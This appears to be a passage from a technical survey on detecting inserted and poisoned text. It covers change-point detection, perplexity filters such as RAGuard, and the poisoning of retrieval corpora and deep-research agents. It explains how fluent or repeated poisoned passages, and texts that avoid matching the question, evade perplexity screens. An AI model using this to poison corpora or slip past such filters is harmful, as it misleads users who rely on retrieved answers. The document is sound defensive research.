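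### Intruder sentences

In *Evaluating Document Coherence Modelling*, Shen, Mistica and colleagues (2021) had already studied a version of the problem without attackers. They took the openings of 106,352 Wikipedia articles and 72,670 CNN news stories, most about five sentences long, and in nearly half of them replaced one sentence with a sentence from one of the ten most similar documents. They never replaced the opening sentence, and they rejected substitutes that closely resembled the original, since spotting those often required outside knowledge. Where they had a choice, they used substitutes that the language model XLNet had failed to spot.

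They then trained several language models to find the intruders. The table gives the results for the best one, ALBERT-xxLarge, and for people.

| Who judged | Training documents | Test documents | Documents judged correctly | F1 for intruder sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 81.7% | 71.5 |
| ALBERT | CNN | Wikipedia | 66.6% | 33.2 |
| People | – | Wikipedia | 66.6% | 35.9 |
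| ALBERT | CNN | CNN | 96.9% | 95.9 |
| ALBERT | Wikipedia | CNN | 89.1% | 86.7 |
| People | – | CNN | 74.0% | 57.8 |

Calling every document intact would have been right for 57.3% of the Wikipedia documents and 50.6% of the CNN ones. ALBERT's advantage over people on Wikipedia disappeared when its training examples came from CNN, so part of what it had learned was specific to one kind of text. ALBERT also needed the training, since it found no intruders on Wikipedia when Shen and colleagues trained only a final classifying layer and left the rest of the model unchanged. The figures for people on CNN come from one of the researchers, who judged 100 documents.

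People did poorly partly because many inserted sentences did not look out of place. Five people judged each Wikipedia document, and all five agreed on a wrong answer for 404 of the altered ones, nearly always because they noticed nothing wrong. Shen and colleagues examined 100 of these documents and found that 93 required fact-checking, which they had told the judges not to do. ALBERT got 181 of the 404 right, and almost all of those required fact-checking too. Its original training data included Wikipedia, so it may have memorized some of the genuine sentences. A tester who relies only on the surrounding text can't draw on such memory, and some false sentences fit that text well.

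Jwalapuram, Joty and Lin (2021), in *Rethinking Self-Supervision Objectives for Generalizable Coherence Modeling*, trained a model on newspaper articles with shuffled sentences, then tested it on the intact and altered versions of Shen and colleagues' documents. The model rated the intact version as more coherent in 93% of CNN pairs and 72% of Wikipedia pairs. This task is easier and has limited practical use, because anyone with both versions could find the altered sentence by comparing them word for word.

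### Looking for a change in the scores

Change-point detection is a statistical method for finding where the average level of a series of numbers shifts. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection*, apply it to documents written partly by people and partly by language models. They give each sentence a score for how machine-written it seems. One such score is the sentence's average log-probability per token minus the average expected for tokens that a language model would have picked at the same positions. They then compare the average scores on either side of each possible boundary:

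statistic = √( n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) ) × | average before − average after |

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of sentences before and after the boundary. The square root reduces the statistic when one side has only a few sentences, because their average is less reliable.

The same calculation works on surprisal. If five sentences have average surprisals of 2.0, 2.2, 1.8, 3.9 and 4.1, the statistic for the four possible boundaries is 0.89, 1.28, 2.19 and 1.45. The largest value marks the most likely boundary, which is after the third sentence. Comparing only the two halves of a passage couldn't locate the boundary. An insertion in the middle of a document has two boundaries, and genuine text on both sides can mask the shift. Li and colleagues therefore apply the test to many randomly chosen stretches and start with the shortest one that shows a clear change. They also give long sentences more weight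 because their scores are less noisy.

In the main test, each document had one boundary, and the error measure was WindowDiff, which is 0 for perfect segmentation. The weighted method had errors of 0.19 on encyclopedia text, 0.10 on news and 0.28 on stories. Classifying each sentence separately gave errors of 0.24, 0.70 and 0.91, mostly because it produced far too many boundaries. The weighted method's result on stories is less impressive because TextTiling, an older method that divides text by topic, had an error of 0.31 there without finding a boundary in any document.

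Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, apply change-point detection token by token to find hostile text at the end of users' requests. They measure entropy, which is the model's expected surprisal before the next token is known. Their software estimates a normal level from the operator's fixed instructions and keeps a running total of how far each token's entropy exceeds it. The total can't fall below zero, and the software raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. The estimated start of the insertion is the last point where the total was zero.

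The test of the running total used 1,012 hostile requests and 1,012 harmless ones chosen to have similar perplexities. With Llama-2-7B, plain perplexity had an AUC of 0.46 and the running total 0.88. The running total also located the hostile text better, with 79.6% of its alarms inside the inserted stretch, compared with 17% to 46% for windowed perplexity. Because the hostile text always ran to the end of the request, the test did not measure how well these methods find where an insertion ends.

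None of these methods compares statements with facts. If an editor asks a chatbot to tidy one paragraph of a guideline, the authorship changes twice, but every dose may still be correct. If someone uses the same chatbot to write both the guideline and a false paragraph, the paragraph may leave no change in the scores. A change point can narrow where to look, but someone still has to check that passage against facts from outside the document.

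### Short insertions, honest breaks, lists and quotations

Short insertions are hard to find for a reason that Li and colleagues' theory makes precise. They proved that the unweighted method very probably finds the right number of boundaries, and places them accurately, if

d²m ≥ c σ² ln(N/δ)

where d is the difference between the two average scores, m is the number of sentences in the shortest stretch, σ² is the largest variance of a sentence's score, N is the number of sentences in the document, δ is the accepted chance of failure and c is a constant. Halving the difference means that the stretch must be four times as long to meet the condition. A single wrong date is about the worst case, because m is 1 and the date is diluted by the rest of its sentence. Its effect on later text is also tiny, unless that text mentions the date again.

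Text with no inserted passage can also change topic abruptly. A company handbook may go straight from holiday pay to fire exits, which raises surprisal at the start of the new topic and can make the contextual inconsistency score positive. People also mistake breaks in the flow for insertions. Shen and colleagues found 11 intact Wikipedia documents in which all five judges reported an intruder because references or web addresses interrupted the text.

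In a list of part numbers or side effects, each entry may not help much to predict the next. Removing an entry then barely changes the probability of later ones, whether or not it is genuine, so this change is a poor way to identify inserted entries. Surprisal isn't much better, because a correct part number can be as hard to predict as a wrong one.

Change-point detection may mark both ends of a long quotation, because the wording is another person's even though the quotation belongs in the text. Some quotations also contradict the surrounding text on purpose. An article that debunks a claim about vaccines will usually quote the claim, and the better a scorer is at detecting contradictions, the more likely it is to flag that quotation.

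## Screening a retrieval corpus for poisoned passages

Almost all published trials of perplexity as a screen for poisoned passages have used plain perplexity, which scores each passage without conditioning on established facts. Nobody appears to have published a trial of a conditional-perplexity filter on a retrieval corpus, so we can only infer what conditioning might add from where plain perplexity fails and from an argument about RAG systems with knowledge graphs.

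### Garbled text and fluent text

Researchers first used plain perplexity to catch hostile prompts typed by users, as *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) notes, and later applied it to retrieval corpora. It works when the hostile text reads less naturally than ordinary text. When software searches for a string of tokens that has a desired effect on a model, the result often doesn't read as language, and plain perplexity finds it easily. For example, the documents meant to stop a RAG system from answering had an average perplexity about 18 times that of clean text.

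PoisonedRAG, a 2024 paper, gave an early sign that this success would not carry over to fluent text. It inserted five false texts for each of 100 questions, then computed the perplexity of every clean and poisoned text. It tested one version of the attack written entirely in ordinary language and another in which software had optimised part of each text. The AUC was slightly higher for the optimised version, but in both cases a threshold that caught most of the poisoned texts also flagged a large share of the clean ones. A garbled stretch evidently has to make up a good part of a text before it noticeably raises the text's perplexity.

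*GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on poisoned text aimed at systems with knowledge graphs. The AUC was 0.53, close to guessing, when GPT-4o wrote the poisoned text, and 0.68 when a Llama model wrote it. In the Llama case, catching 80% of the poisoned text meant flagging 60% of the clean text. In a corpus of 10,000 passages with 100 poisoned ones, that threshold would flag 80 poisoned passages and 5,940 clean ones. Only 1.3% of the flagged passages would be poisoned, compared with 1% of the unfiltered corpus.

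These figures warrant some caution because Liang and colleagues, like the PoisonedRAG researchers, say they calculated perplexity with a tokenizer. They also expected text written by language models to have higher perplexity than text written by people, but later results mostly suggest the opposite.

### When poisoned text scores lower

*Beyond Explicit Refusals* concerns passages meant to make a RAG system reply fluently without answering the question. Besides the two question sets with AUCs of 0.548 and 0.760, the study used FiQA, a set of financial questions, where the AUC was 0.197. This means that a randomly chosen hostile passage had higher perplexity than a randomly chosen clean one only about a fifth of the time. Average perplexity was 11.4 for hostile passages and 20.1 for clean ones.

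An AUC that far below 0.5 is informative, because a filter that flagged *low* perplexity would have reached 0.803 on the same passages. The table shows the effect of this reversal on all three sets.

| Question set | Hostile passages | Clean passages | AUC if high perplexity is suspicious | AUC if low perplexity is suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 275 | 495 | 0.548 | 0.452 |
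| HotpotQA | 236 | 477 | 0.760 | 0.240 |
| FiQA | 275 | 488 | 0.197 | 0.803 |

Neither direction of the filter works on all three. To choose one, a tester would need known poisoned passages on the same subject, and would have to hope that the next attacker wrote the same way. Reversing the filter would also penalise the clearest genuine passages.

Flagging both extremes would not help much either, because the hostile passages cluster inside the range of ordinary text and most outliers are genuine. On FiQA, the hostile passages had a standard deviation of only 1.9, compared with 13.9 for the clean ones, and the difference was even greater on Natural Questions.

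Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found the same reversal in web text. Deep-research agents are AI systems that run many searches and write a cited report. They often draw on pages that anyone can add to, such as Reddit threads, and such pages made up 17% to 23% of the URLs that three open systems retrieved. The researchers altered search results on their way to the agent, without posting anything online, then checked whether three scores could distinguish 300 snippets with added poisoned text from 300 genuine ones of similar length.

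| Score | Genuine snippets | Poisoned snippets | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity | 3.51 | 3.29 | 0.675 |
| Average log-rank | 1.88 | 1.78 | 0.615 |
| Binoculars | 1.17 | 1.14 | 0.650 |

Log-rank measures how far down the scorer's list of likely tokens each actual token comes. Binoculars is a ratio computed from two versions of GPT-2 and is meant to adjust for how predictable a text should be. All three scores were lower for the poisoned snippets. The GPT-2 values are probably average surprisals, because a perplexity of 3.5 would be implausibly low for forum posts. If so, they correspond to perplexities of about 33 and 27.

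The AUCs in this table only make sense if low scores count as suspicious. A standard filter, which flags high perplexity, would have an AUC of about 0.325. It would mostly throw out genuine posts, because people on forums write with slang, typos and half-finished sentences, and a language model writing an advertisement doesn't.

Repetition can lower perplexity much more than fluency can, because a scorer assigns high probability to a copy of text it has just processed. Suppose a false statement of 20 tokens has an average surprisal of 4 nats, which is a perplexity of 54.6. If a text contains the statement five times and the last four copies average 0.2 nats, the average for the whole text is 0.96 nats and its perplexity is 2.6. The repetition doesn't make the statement more plausible, but a perplexity filter would rate this text above nearly anything a person wrote.

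*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) surveyed 21 evaluations of defences against poisoning. In four of them, the poisoned texts repeated a fragment two to ten times. A simple check for repeated phrases would find such texts. Scoring each sentence given only the established facts would also remove the advantage they gain from repetition.

### Comparing the two halves of a passage

*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* proposes RAGuard, a filter that also uses no outside facts but compares parts of the same passage with each other. Its premise is that one part of a poisoned text reads less naturally than another, while genuine texts are more consistent.

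When a question arrives, RAGuard retrieves 15 passages where the ordinary system would take five. In the tests, each question had five poisoned texts, so at least two thirds of this larger set were clean. The software splits each passage into two roughly equal parts, and GPT-2 computes the average surprisal of each part separately. Two scores follow:

difference = average surprisal of first half − average surprisal of second half

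maximum = the larger of the two averages

The difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the two halves' perplexities, so a difference of 1.2 means the first half has 3.3 times the perplexity of the second. The maximum is included because the difference is small when both halves are unusual.

RAGuard sets its cut-offs from 1,000 texts drawn at random from the corpus. It flags a passage if its difference falls among the lowest or highest 2.5% of those in the sample, or if its maximum falls among the highest 2.5%. This method assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but it does assume that the sample is nearly all clean. That was safe in the test on Natural Questions, where 500 poisoned texts among 2.68 million would put an average of 0.19 in the sample. In a small corpus with many poisoned texts, those in the sample would widen the cut-offs, so RAGuard would catch fewer of them.

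Suppose the sample gives cut-offs of −0.9 and 0.8 for the difference and 4.6 for the maximum. The surprisals below are invented.

| Passage | First half | Second half | Difference | Maximum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 | Passes |
| Uneven | 4.4 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 4.4 | Flagged for its difference |
| Odd throughout | 4.9 | 4.8 | 0.1 | 4.9 | Flagged for its maximum |
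| Fluent, with a wrong year | 3.3 | 3.1 | 0.2 | 3.3 | Passes |

The uneven passage has an average perplexity of 3.7, which might well be normal for the corpus, so splitting it reveals unevenness that whole-text perplexity doesn't show. The wrong year passes the screen because no part of the calculation depends on whether the year is right.

RAGuard's third test flags passages that resemble the user's question unusually closely. This test doesn't use perplexity. RAGuard removes any passage that fails even one test, then gives the five most relevant remaining passages to the language model.

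The table gives the reported results on texts from the PoisonedRAG attack. Each cell lists the false-positive rate, then the miss rate. The windowed method scores short stretches of each text.

| Question set | Whole-text perplexity | Windowed perplexity | RAGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 69.7%, 40.7% | 20.4%, 29.2% | 2.8%, 3.8% |
| MS MARCO | 39.6%, 41.6% | 19.7%, 28.5% | 3.9%, 7.6% |
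| HotpotQA | 70.4%, 58.7% | 19.3%, 27.4% | 9.9%, 5.9% |

Whole-text perplexity did worse than guessing on two of the three sets. On HotpotQA it flagged 70.4% of the clean texts but only 41.3% of the poisoned ones, so these fluent poisoned texts also tended to have lower perplexity than genuine ones.

RAGuard missed at most 0.2% of the documents meant to stop the system from answering, while whole-text perplexity missed about a quarter of them. The system answered none of the targeted questions correctly with no defence, and at least 97% of them correctly with RAGuard. When GPT-4 or human annotators rewrote the poisoned texts to look ordinary, RAGuard missed between 0.8% and 7.7% of them. GPT-2 and a model with 560 million parameters both worked better as scorers than a model with 1.3 billion, which is another reason to start with a small scorer.

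It is harder to say how much of this comes from perplexity. With only the two perplexity scores, the miss rate was 10.7% on Natural Questions, 29.5% on HotpotQA and 35.0% on MS MARCO. The test for resemblance to the question therefore seems to account for much of the detection, and it would help little against a poisoned passage that resembled the question no more than genuine ones do.

The figures for these reduced versions also conflict with the main results. On MS MARCO, the perplexity scores alone caught 65.0% of the poisoned texts and the resemblance test alone caught 20.2%, so together they could catch at most 85.2%, but the reported figure for the full method is 92.4%. The false-positive rates conflict too. On Natural Questions, the difference score and the resemblance test together flagged 40.0% of clean texts. The full method flags everything those two flag, so its rate should be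 at least 40.0%, but the reported rate is 2.8%.

The two sets of figures can't have come from the same passages with the same cut-offs, so there is some reason to doubt the very low error rates. Kumar and Sahaym measured a miss rate of 19.1% when they rebuilt RAGuard and ran it on the original attack's texts.

Even if the reported rates are right, they depend on the poisoned texts being uneven or unusually close to the question, and an attacker can write a false text that is neither.

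### Does a knowledge graph resist contradictions?

Chen and colleagues make the most direct case that conditional perplexity matters for a poisoned corpus. They argue that a passage that contradicts facts already in a knowledge graph has high conditional perplexity given those facts, so it integrates poorly with the graph, ranks low in retrieval and has little effect on the answer. If they are right, graph systems already have some protection against plain contradictions, and a defender could strengthen it by computing conditional perplexity directly.

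The first part of the evidence firmly shows that older kinds of poisoned text succeeded far less often on graph systems. The table shows how often texts from the PoisonedRAG attack led each system to the attacker's answer, as judged by GPT-4o.

| System | Stories | Medical guidelines | MuSiQue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG without a graph | 82.9% | 72.2% | 84.2% | 79.8% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 57.7% | 20.8% | 58.2% | 45.6% |
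| GraphRAG, local search | 51.5% | 15.2% | 53.6% | 40.1% |
| LightRAG, local search | 36.8% | 14.8% | 47.6% | 33.1% |
| LightRAG, global search | 28.8% | 13.4% | 39.5% | 27.2% |
| GraphRAG, global search | 15.4% | 10.4% | 6.3% | 10.7% |

Local search looks for particular things and relations that match the question. Global search ranks whole clusters by how relevant their summaries are.

Liang and colleagues independently found a similar drop. On MuSiQue questions, which require combining several facts, the attack's success rate fell from 88.4% without a graph to 57.6% with GraphRAG. On their other three question sets, it fell by 11 to 29 points. They counted any wrong answer as a successful attack, so their figures include some mistakes the system would have made anyway.

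But the table contains evidence against this explanation. GraphRAG's two search modes faced the same attack on the same documents, so the contradiction was equally improbable in both, yet the attack succeeded 40.1% of the time in one and 10.7% in the other. The search method evidently affects the success rate a great deal, and neither mode ranks by perplexity. Chen and colleagues say that graph retrieval selects material by its relevance, the size of its cluster and its connections.

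Liang and colleagues explain the drop without mentioning conditional perplexity. While building the graph, a language model rewrites each document as a set of things and relations, and it may leave out the false part. Given the true and false versions together, it tends to write down the true one. Retrieval then favours entries with many links, and an entry that appears only in a poisoned passage has few compared with most established entries. This account fits the way the systems work, although the study didn't test its parts separately.

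Passages that connect poorly to the graph may well also have high conditional perplexity. A passage that mentions many of the people, drugs or places already in the graph will attach to it in more places, and will also share vocabulary with the established facts, which lowers its surprisal. A strong correlation between perplexity and failed attacks therefore wouldn't show that perplexity caused the failures.

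Nobody has measured that correlation. Chen and colleagues report no conditional perplexities in the main text or the appendix. They tested three defences that don't use perplexity: rewording the user's question, telling the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, and scanning that text for suspicious patterns. At least 98.6% of the poisoned tokens survived each one, and the attack's success rate fell by less than one percentage point. The poor results of these defences are not evidence for or against screening by conditional perplexity.

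The derivation has a weakness too. A false claim presented as coherent with known facts can have a low conditional perplexity, and Chen and colleagues try to prove this by comparing a claim on its own with a longer text that contains it. Suppose the claim has *n* tokens and the scorer gives it probability *p* after the facts. Its conditional perplexity is

p^(−1/n)

Suppose the longer text has 2*n* tokens and a total probability of *q*. Its conditional perplexity is

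q^(−1/(2n))

The derivation assumes that *q* is larger than *p*, but the second perplexity would be far lower even if the two probabilities were equal, because it would then be the square root of the first. A claim with a perplexity of 100 would become a text with a perplexity of 10. This dilution affects any average over a longer text, and it would occur even if the added words did not make the claim more believable.

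The proof also treats the claim as almost certain once the scorer has read the rest of the longer text. That can't be true of a claim longer than a few tokens. If a scorer gave each of 40 tokens a probability of 0.9, which is very high for ordinary prose, the whole claim would have a probability of about 0.015. The surrounding text could still make the claim much more predictable, so the conclusion may be right about the direction of the effect, but its size would have to be measured.

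The first quantity, *p*^(−1/*n*), is more useful to a defender because it is the perplexity of the false claim given only the trusted facts. A filter can compute it by scoring each sentence separately, with only those facts as context. The surrounding text then can't dilute the score or make the claim more predictable. If the premise about contradictions is correct, the score should stay high regardless of what the rest of the passage says. This is the most promising form of the filter, but it hasn't been tested.

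### What trusted facts could add

Plain perplexity fails to detect fluent poisoned passages because it doesn't measure whether a passage agrees with anything. Conditioning on the established facts adds some of that information. The context gap also removes much of the effect of style, which varied in direction between collections, so a sloppy forum post and a polished advertisement should differ less in their gaps than in their perplexities. This makes a reasonable case for conditioning when a poisoned passage contradicts something the facts cover.

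Many poisoned passages don't contradict any established facts. In one of the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the added text recommended an invented restaurant in Austin. A list of real restaurants in the city doesn't rule out one more, so given the facts, the invented restaurant would be about as probable as a genuine new one. In another test, the agents recommended a nonexistent food supplement in 10% of 460 runs. A filter that looked for contradictions would probably have let the text about the supplement through.

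The test can also make the opposite mistake and flag genuine corrections. If a clinical guideline changes a recommended dose, the new version contradicts the old one and may get the same negative gap as a poisoned passage with a false dose. The score can't distinguish the two because they differ in who issued the change, which it doesn't measure.

The facts also have to come from a source the attacker can't edit. In the original PoisonedRAG tests on Natural Questions, five passages were retrieved for each targeted question, and on average about 96% of them were poisoned. If a tester used those passages as the established facts, a poisoned text would agree with nearly all of them, and a true one would seem to contradict the facts.

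*When Context Bites* (2026) measured the average probability that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave to the tokens of its own answers after reading the retrieved passages, which is a conditional score for the answer. With poisoned passages, the probabilities were higher and varied less, and repeated answers to the same question were more alike. This suggests that low conditional perplexity in an answer is not a sign that its sources are sound.

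Liang and colleagues had tested the opposite idea, that poisoned text might make a model's reasoning inconsistent from one attempt to the next. Checking for inconsistency prevented roughly 10% of attacks on their geographical and medical questions and was ineffective on their computer security questions.

*Trustworthy RAG* (2026) describes a detector that looks for contradictions between passages without using perplexity. A verifier compares the retrieved documents in pairs, and the first half of each document with its second half. The detector limits how much one poisoned document can raise the suspicion scores of its clean neighbours. A perplexity filter would need a similar safeguard because the summed context gap is roughly symmetric, so a false passage would count against a true one about as much as the true one would count against it.

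Deciding which side to believe requires evidence from outside the text, and the obvious candidate is a record of where each document came from. Liang and colleagues added a trust rating to every entry in a corpus, giving questionable sources three out of five and clean ones five out of five. The success rate of their attack on MuSiQue questions fell from 89.2% to 45.7%. The ratings were correct by construction, so the result shows that knowing which sources to trust helps, but leaves open how a defender would find out. A conditional-perplexity filter needs the same knowledge, because someone has to decide which documents count as established.

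Computing demands are a smaller obstacle for a fixed corpus than for the open web, because a company can score a document once, when it arrives, and again if the relevant facts change. A deep-research agent retrieves new pages for every question. Zhang and colleagues estimate that asking a language model to judge every retrieved page would increase the number of model calls by 33% to 61% in three open systems. Conditional perplexity with a small scorer would need less computing per page, but the agent would first have to find trusted facts about each page's subject.

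The missing trial would not be hard to run. The medical questions Chen and colleagues used are based on published cancer guidelines, which could serve as the established facts. Poisoned passages for those questions already exist. The clean comparison texts should include guideline revisions and reports of new findings, as well as restatements of existing guidance. Scoring every sentence with and without the guidelines would show whether using the facts improves on plain perplexity, and how many genuine revisions the filter would remove along with the poisoned passages.

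## Setting a threshold and judging a detector

A tester has to choose the score beyond which a filter flags a passage. A high conditional perplexity or a low context gap is suspicious, but the tester chooses the threshold the same way for both measures.

The tester first scores a sample of clean passages from the corpus, using the same scorer, template and number of established facts as the finished filter. The people responsible for the corpus then decide what false-positive rate they can tolerate. If they choose 1%, the conditional-perplexity threshold is the 99th percentile of the clean passages' scores. Finally, the tester measures the miss rate on poisoned passages that were not used to choose the threshold or any other part of the filter.

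The clean sample should resemble the passages the filter will screen. New documents in a hospital's corpus include revisions and reports of new findings, so a sample of old, settled guidance would set the threshold too low.

### How far a percentile can be trusted

A percentile threshold works whatever the shape of the distribution, which matters because perplexities have a long upper tail. For the clean Natural Questions passages in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, a threshold two standard deviations above the average would have been 231, about eight times the average, because a few extreme passages inflate both the average and the standard deviation.

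The sample also has to be large, since a high percentile depends on a handful of scores. Kumar and Sahaym set most of their thresholds on at most 200 clean passages and point out that the 99th percentile is then the second-highest score. For an intended false-positive rate of 1%, the table gives the range that contains the true rate nine times out of ten, assuming that the sample and the passages screened later are independent draws from the same source.

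| Clean passages in the sample | Threshold | True false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Second-highest score | 0.2% to 2.4% |
| 1,000 | Tenth-highest score | 0.5% to 1.6% |
| 10,000 | Hundredth-highest score | 0.8% to 1.2% |

Real filters have missed their targets by more. When Kumar and Sahaym aimed to flag 1% of the good passages in four collections, plain perplexity flagged 0.3%, and DRS, a detector that looks for unusual embeddings, flagged 10.3%. In an earlier draft of their paper, they had fitted DRS to 199 passages, too few for embeddings of 384 numbers each, and it flagged 94.5% of the good medical passages.

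Combining several tests also raises the false-positive rate. RAGuard has four cut-offs that each exclude 2.5% of its sample, so it may flag up to 10% of good passages, and Kumar and Sahaym measured 9.8%. Judging a passage by its worst sentence raises the rate in the same way, so a tester who does this should set the cut-off at a percentile of the worst-sentence scores.

Poison in the supposedly clean sample has the opposite effect. Suppose 2% of the sample is poisoned, and every poisoned passage scores higher than every good one. A threshold at the 99th percentile falls in the middle of the poisoned scores, so even a filter with an AUC of 1 misses about half of the poison. A safer sample uses passages that someone has checked, or that date from before outsiders could add text.

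A small sample also makes the estimated miss rate imprecise. *Trustworthy RAG* used 15 poisoned samples per run. Even a detector that caught all 15 could have a long-run miss rate of up to 18%, at 95% confidence.

### Fifty poisoned passages in a million

Suppose a corpus of one million passages contains 50 poisoned ones. A filter catches 80% of the poisoned passages and flags 60% of the good ones, as plain perplexity did with poisoned text written by a Llama model. It finds 40 of the 50, but it also flags about 600,000 good passages, so only about one in 15,000 flagged passages is poisoned.

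A filter that caught the same 80% with a false-positive rate of 1% would be much better, but it would still flag about 10,000 good passages, and only one flag in 251 would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be 0.004%, or one good passage in 25,000. Setting a threshold that strict would require a sample of several hundred thousand passages known to be good.

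The calculation is quite different for the ten passages that a retriever returns for one question. Suppose the 50 poisoned passages target ten questions, five for each, and the retriever returns all five whenever a user asks the question they target.

| What the filter screens | False-positive rate | Poisoned passages caught | Good passages flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
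| Whole corpus | 60% | 40 of 50 | 599,970 | 0.007% |
| Whole corpus | 1% | 40 of 50 | about 10,000 | 0.4% |
| Ten passages for a targeted question | 60% | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 57% |
| Ten passages for a targeted question | 1% | 4 of 5 | 0.05 of 5, on average | 99% |

The filter in the last row is very useful, but only for questions that someone has targeted, and the operator doesn't know which those are. If users ask 100,000 questions and ten are targeted, the filter screens a million retrieved passages, 50 of them poisoned, which are the same totals as for the whole corpus. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an untargeted question has roughly a 10% chance of losing at least one of its ten good passages.

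Published tests mostly resemble the targeted rows. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, poisoned passages made up between 9% and 75% of what the retriever returned, depending on the collection and the attack. The AUC does not reflect the difference, because it compares one poisoned passage with one good one, regardless of how rare poisoned passages are.

How many false alarms are worth accepting depends on the costs. Let ρ be the cost of letting a poisoned passage through, divided by the cost of blocking a good one. If a passage has probability p of being poisoned, blocking it avoids an expected cost of pρ and incurs one of 1 − p. Blocking is therefore worthwhile when

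p ≥ 1 / (1 + ρ)

Kumar and Sahaym use this standard rule. If a miss does 20 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a passage, blocking is justified only when p is at least 4.8%. When the 1% filter is run on the whole corpus, the flagged passages have an average p of 0.4%, so blocking them all would do more harm than good. If the filter still caught 80% of the poison, its false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.08% for blocking to do as much good as harm.

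### Honest texts contradict each other

Even a perfect detector of contradictions would flag some honest text. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) estimated how often one statement in the English Wikipedia contradicts another. They drew 700 facts at random and checked them with CLAIRE, a system in which a language model searches Wikipedia for evidence against a statement and rates how likely a contradiction is. CLAIRE flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed that 23 of those were contradicted elsewhere in Wikipedia.

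The contradicted facts make up 3.3% of the sample, plus or minus 1.7 percentage points at 99% confidence. This is a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed some contradictions. At the same rate, a corpus of a million passages with one fact each would contain about 33,000 honest contradictions alongside the 50 poisoned passages. If each passage had ten facts and contradictions occurred independently, more than a quarter of the honest passages would contain at least one. No threshold on a consistency score can remove these, since they are real conflicts. A hospital's guidelines may well be more consistent than an encyclopedia that anyone can edit, and a tester could check this with the same kind of survey.

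Many honest errors look just like the wrong year in the sentence about *The Magic Flute*. Semnani and colleagues also assembled 331 confirmed contradictions from well-maintained articles. Of these, 55% were numerical, and in 23% the two numbers differed by only one. In one numerical contradiction, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gave his colleague Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, while Costa's own article said he was born in February 1902, which would make him 34.

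The other 21 facts that CLAIRE flagged were not confirmed as contradictions. In a separate analysis of its mistakes, Semnani and colleagues found that it often confused people or things with the same name, as a scorer might with the two David Bakers. It also compared figures from different years and treated differences of opinion or rounding as factual conflicts. For instance, one article put New York's 5-cent subway fare of 1904 at $2 in 2023 money, and another put it at $1.70. A scorer given $1.70 as an established fact would presumably assign $2 a lower probability, though both may be acceptable.

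Contradictions in the source material can also distort the tests. In FEVEROUS, a collection of claims paired with Wikipedia evidence, other passages in Wikipedia contradicted 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported. A detector that found one of those passages would be right to report a conflict, but the test would count the report as a mistake.

### Corrections, and errors in the established facts

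An overall false-positive rate can hide how often a detector flags corrections, which are meant to contradict the record. Suppose 1% of the good passages arriving in a corpus are corrections. A filter that flagged all of them and no other good passages would have a false-positive rate of only 1%, yet every correction would need a review. Testers should therefore collect a set of genuine corrections and report the false-positive rate on them separately.

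Hardly anyone seems to have done this for poisoning filters. Kumar and Sahaym dropped their test with legitimate updates, and they acknowledge they never tried to separate poison from a legitimate correction.

Better record-keeping would help with some updates. If a new guideline names the older version it replaces, the tester can remove that version from the established facts and score the new one against the rest. A change such as a lower dose of one drug should then conflict with few of the remaining facts. But someone first has to confirm that the replacement is genuine, because otherwise a writer could keep any passage from being compared with the text it contradicts by naming that text as the older version.

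The established facts may also be wrong, like the sentence about Costa's age. If the software deletes whatever conflicts with the record and adds whatever agrees with it, passages supporting an early mistake accumulate, and each later correction conflicts with more of the record.

Deliberately poisoned passages are a worse problem, because they may outnumber the good ones. Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt a filter that uses a verifier to look for contradictions among the retrieved passages and keeps the largest consistent group. On Natural Questions, it missed 93.5% of the poisoned passages and flagged 45.8% of the good ones. Each question had up to five poisoned passages that gave the same false answer, so they probably formed the largest consistent group.

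### A clue in the test passages

Kumar and Sahaym complain more broadly that published results often reflect the test passages more than the detector. Of the 21 published evaluations they surveyed, 12 didn't report a false-positive rate at the threshold the defence would use, and only one reported a ranking measure such as AUC.

At least eight of the evaluations used poisoned passages that contained the target question word for word, a clue that few genuine passages share. Another five had a different clue, such as length or repetition. In the data for *When Context Bites*, the clean passages were all 100 words long and the poisoned ones were longer, so word count alone gave an AUC of 0.999. Kumar and Sahaym couldn't determine how the passages in six of the evaluations were constructed.

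A detector may be designed to pick up such a clue. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a filter that adds a fixed penalty when a document contains the target question verbatim. It also has a component called a perplexity detector, but this measures vocabulary variety and word repetition without using a language model, so its results provide little evidence about perplexity.

Kumar and Sahaym measured how much the clue mattered by testing several detectors on the passages released with the PoisonedRAG attack, with and without the question in each passage. They changed nothing else, and the retriever still returned 93% of the altered passages for their target questions. The table gives the results on Natural Questions.

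| Detector | AUC with the clue | AUC without it | Miss rate with the clue | Miss rate without it | False-positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard, rebuilt | 0.953 | 0.758 | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5%, 6.1% |
| Check for the question alone | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0% | 88.2% | 2.5%, 2.3% |
| Plain perplexity | 0.773 | 0.729 | 100% | 100% | 0.5%, 0.5% |

RAGuard's misses quadrupled while its false-positive rate hardly changed, which is consistent with its reliance on resemblance to the question. When the clue was present, a detector that only checked for the question did better than RAGuard on every measure.

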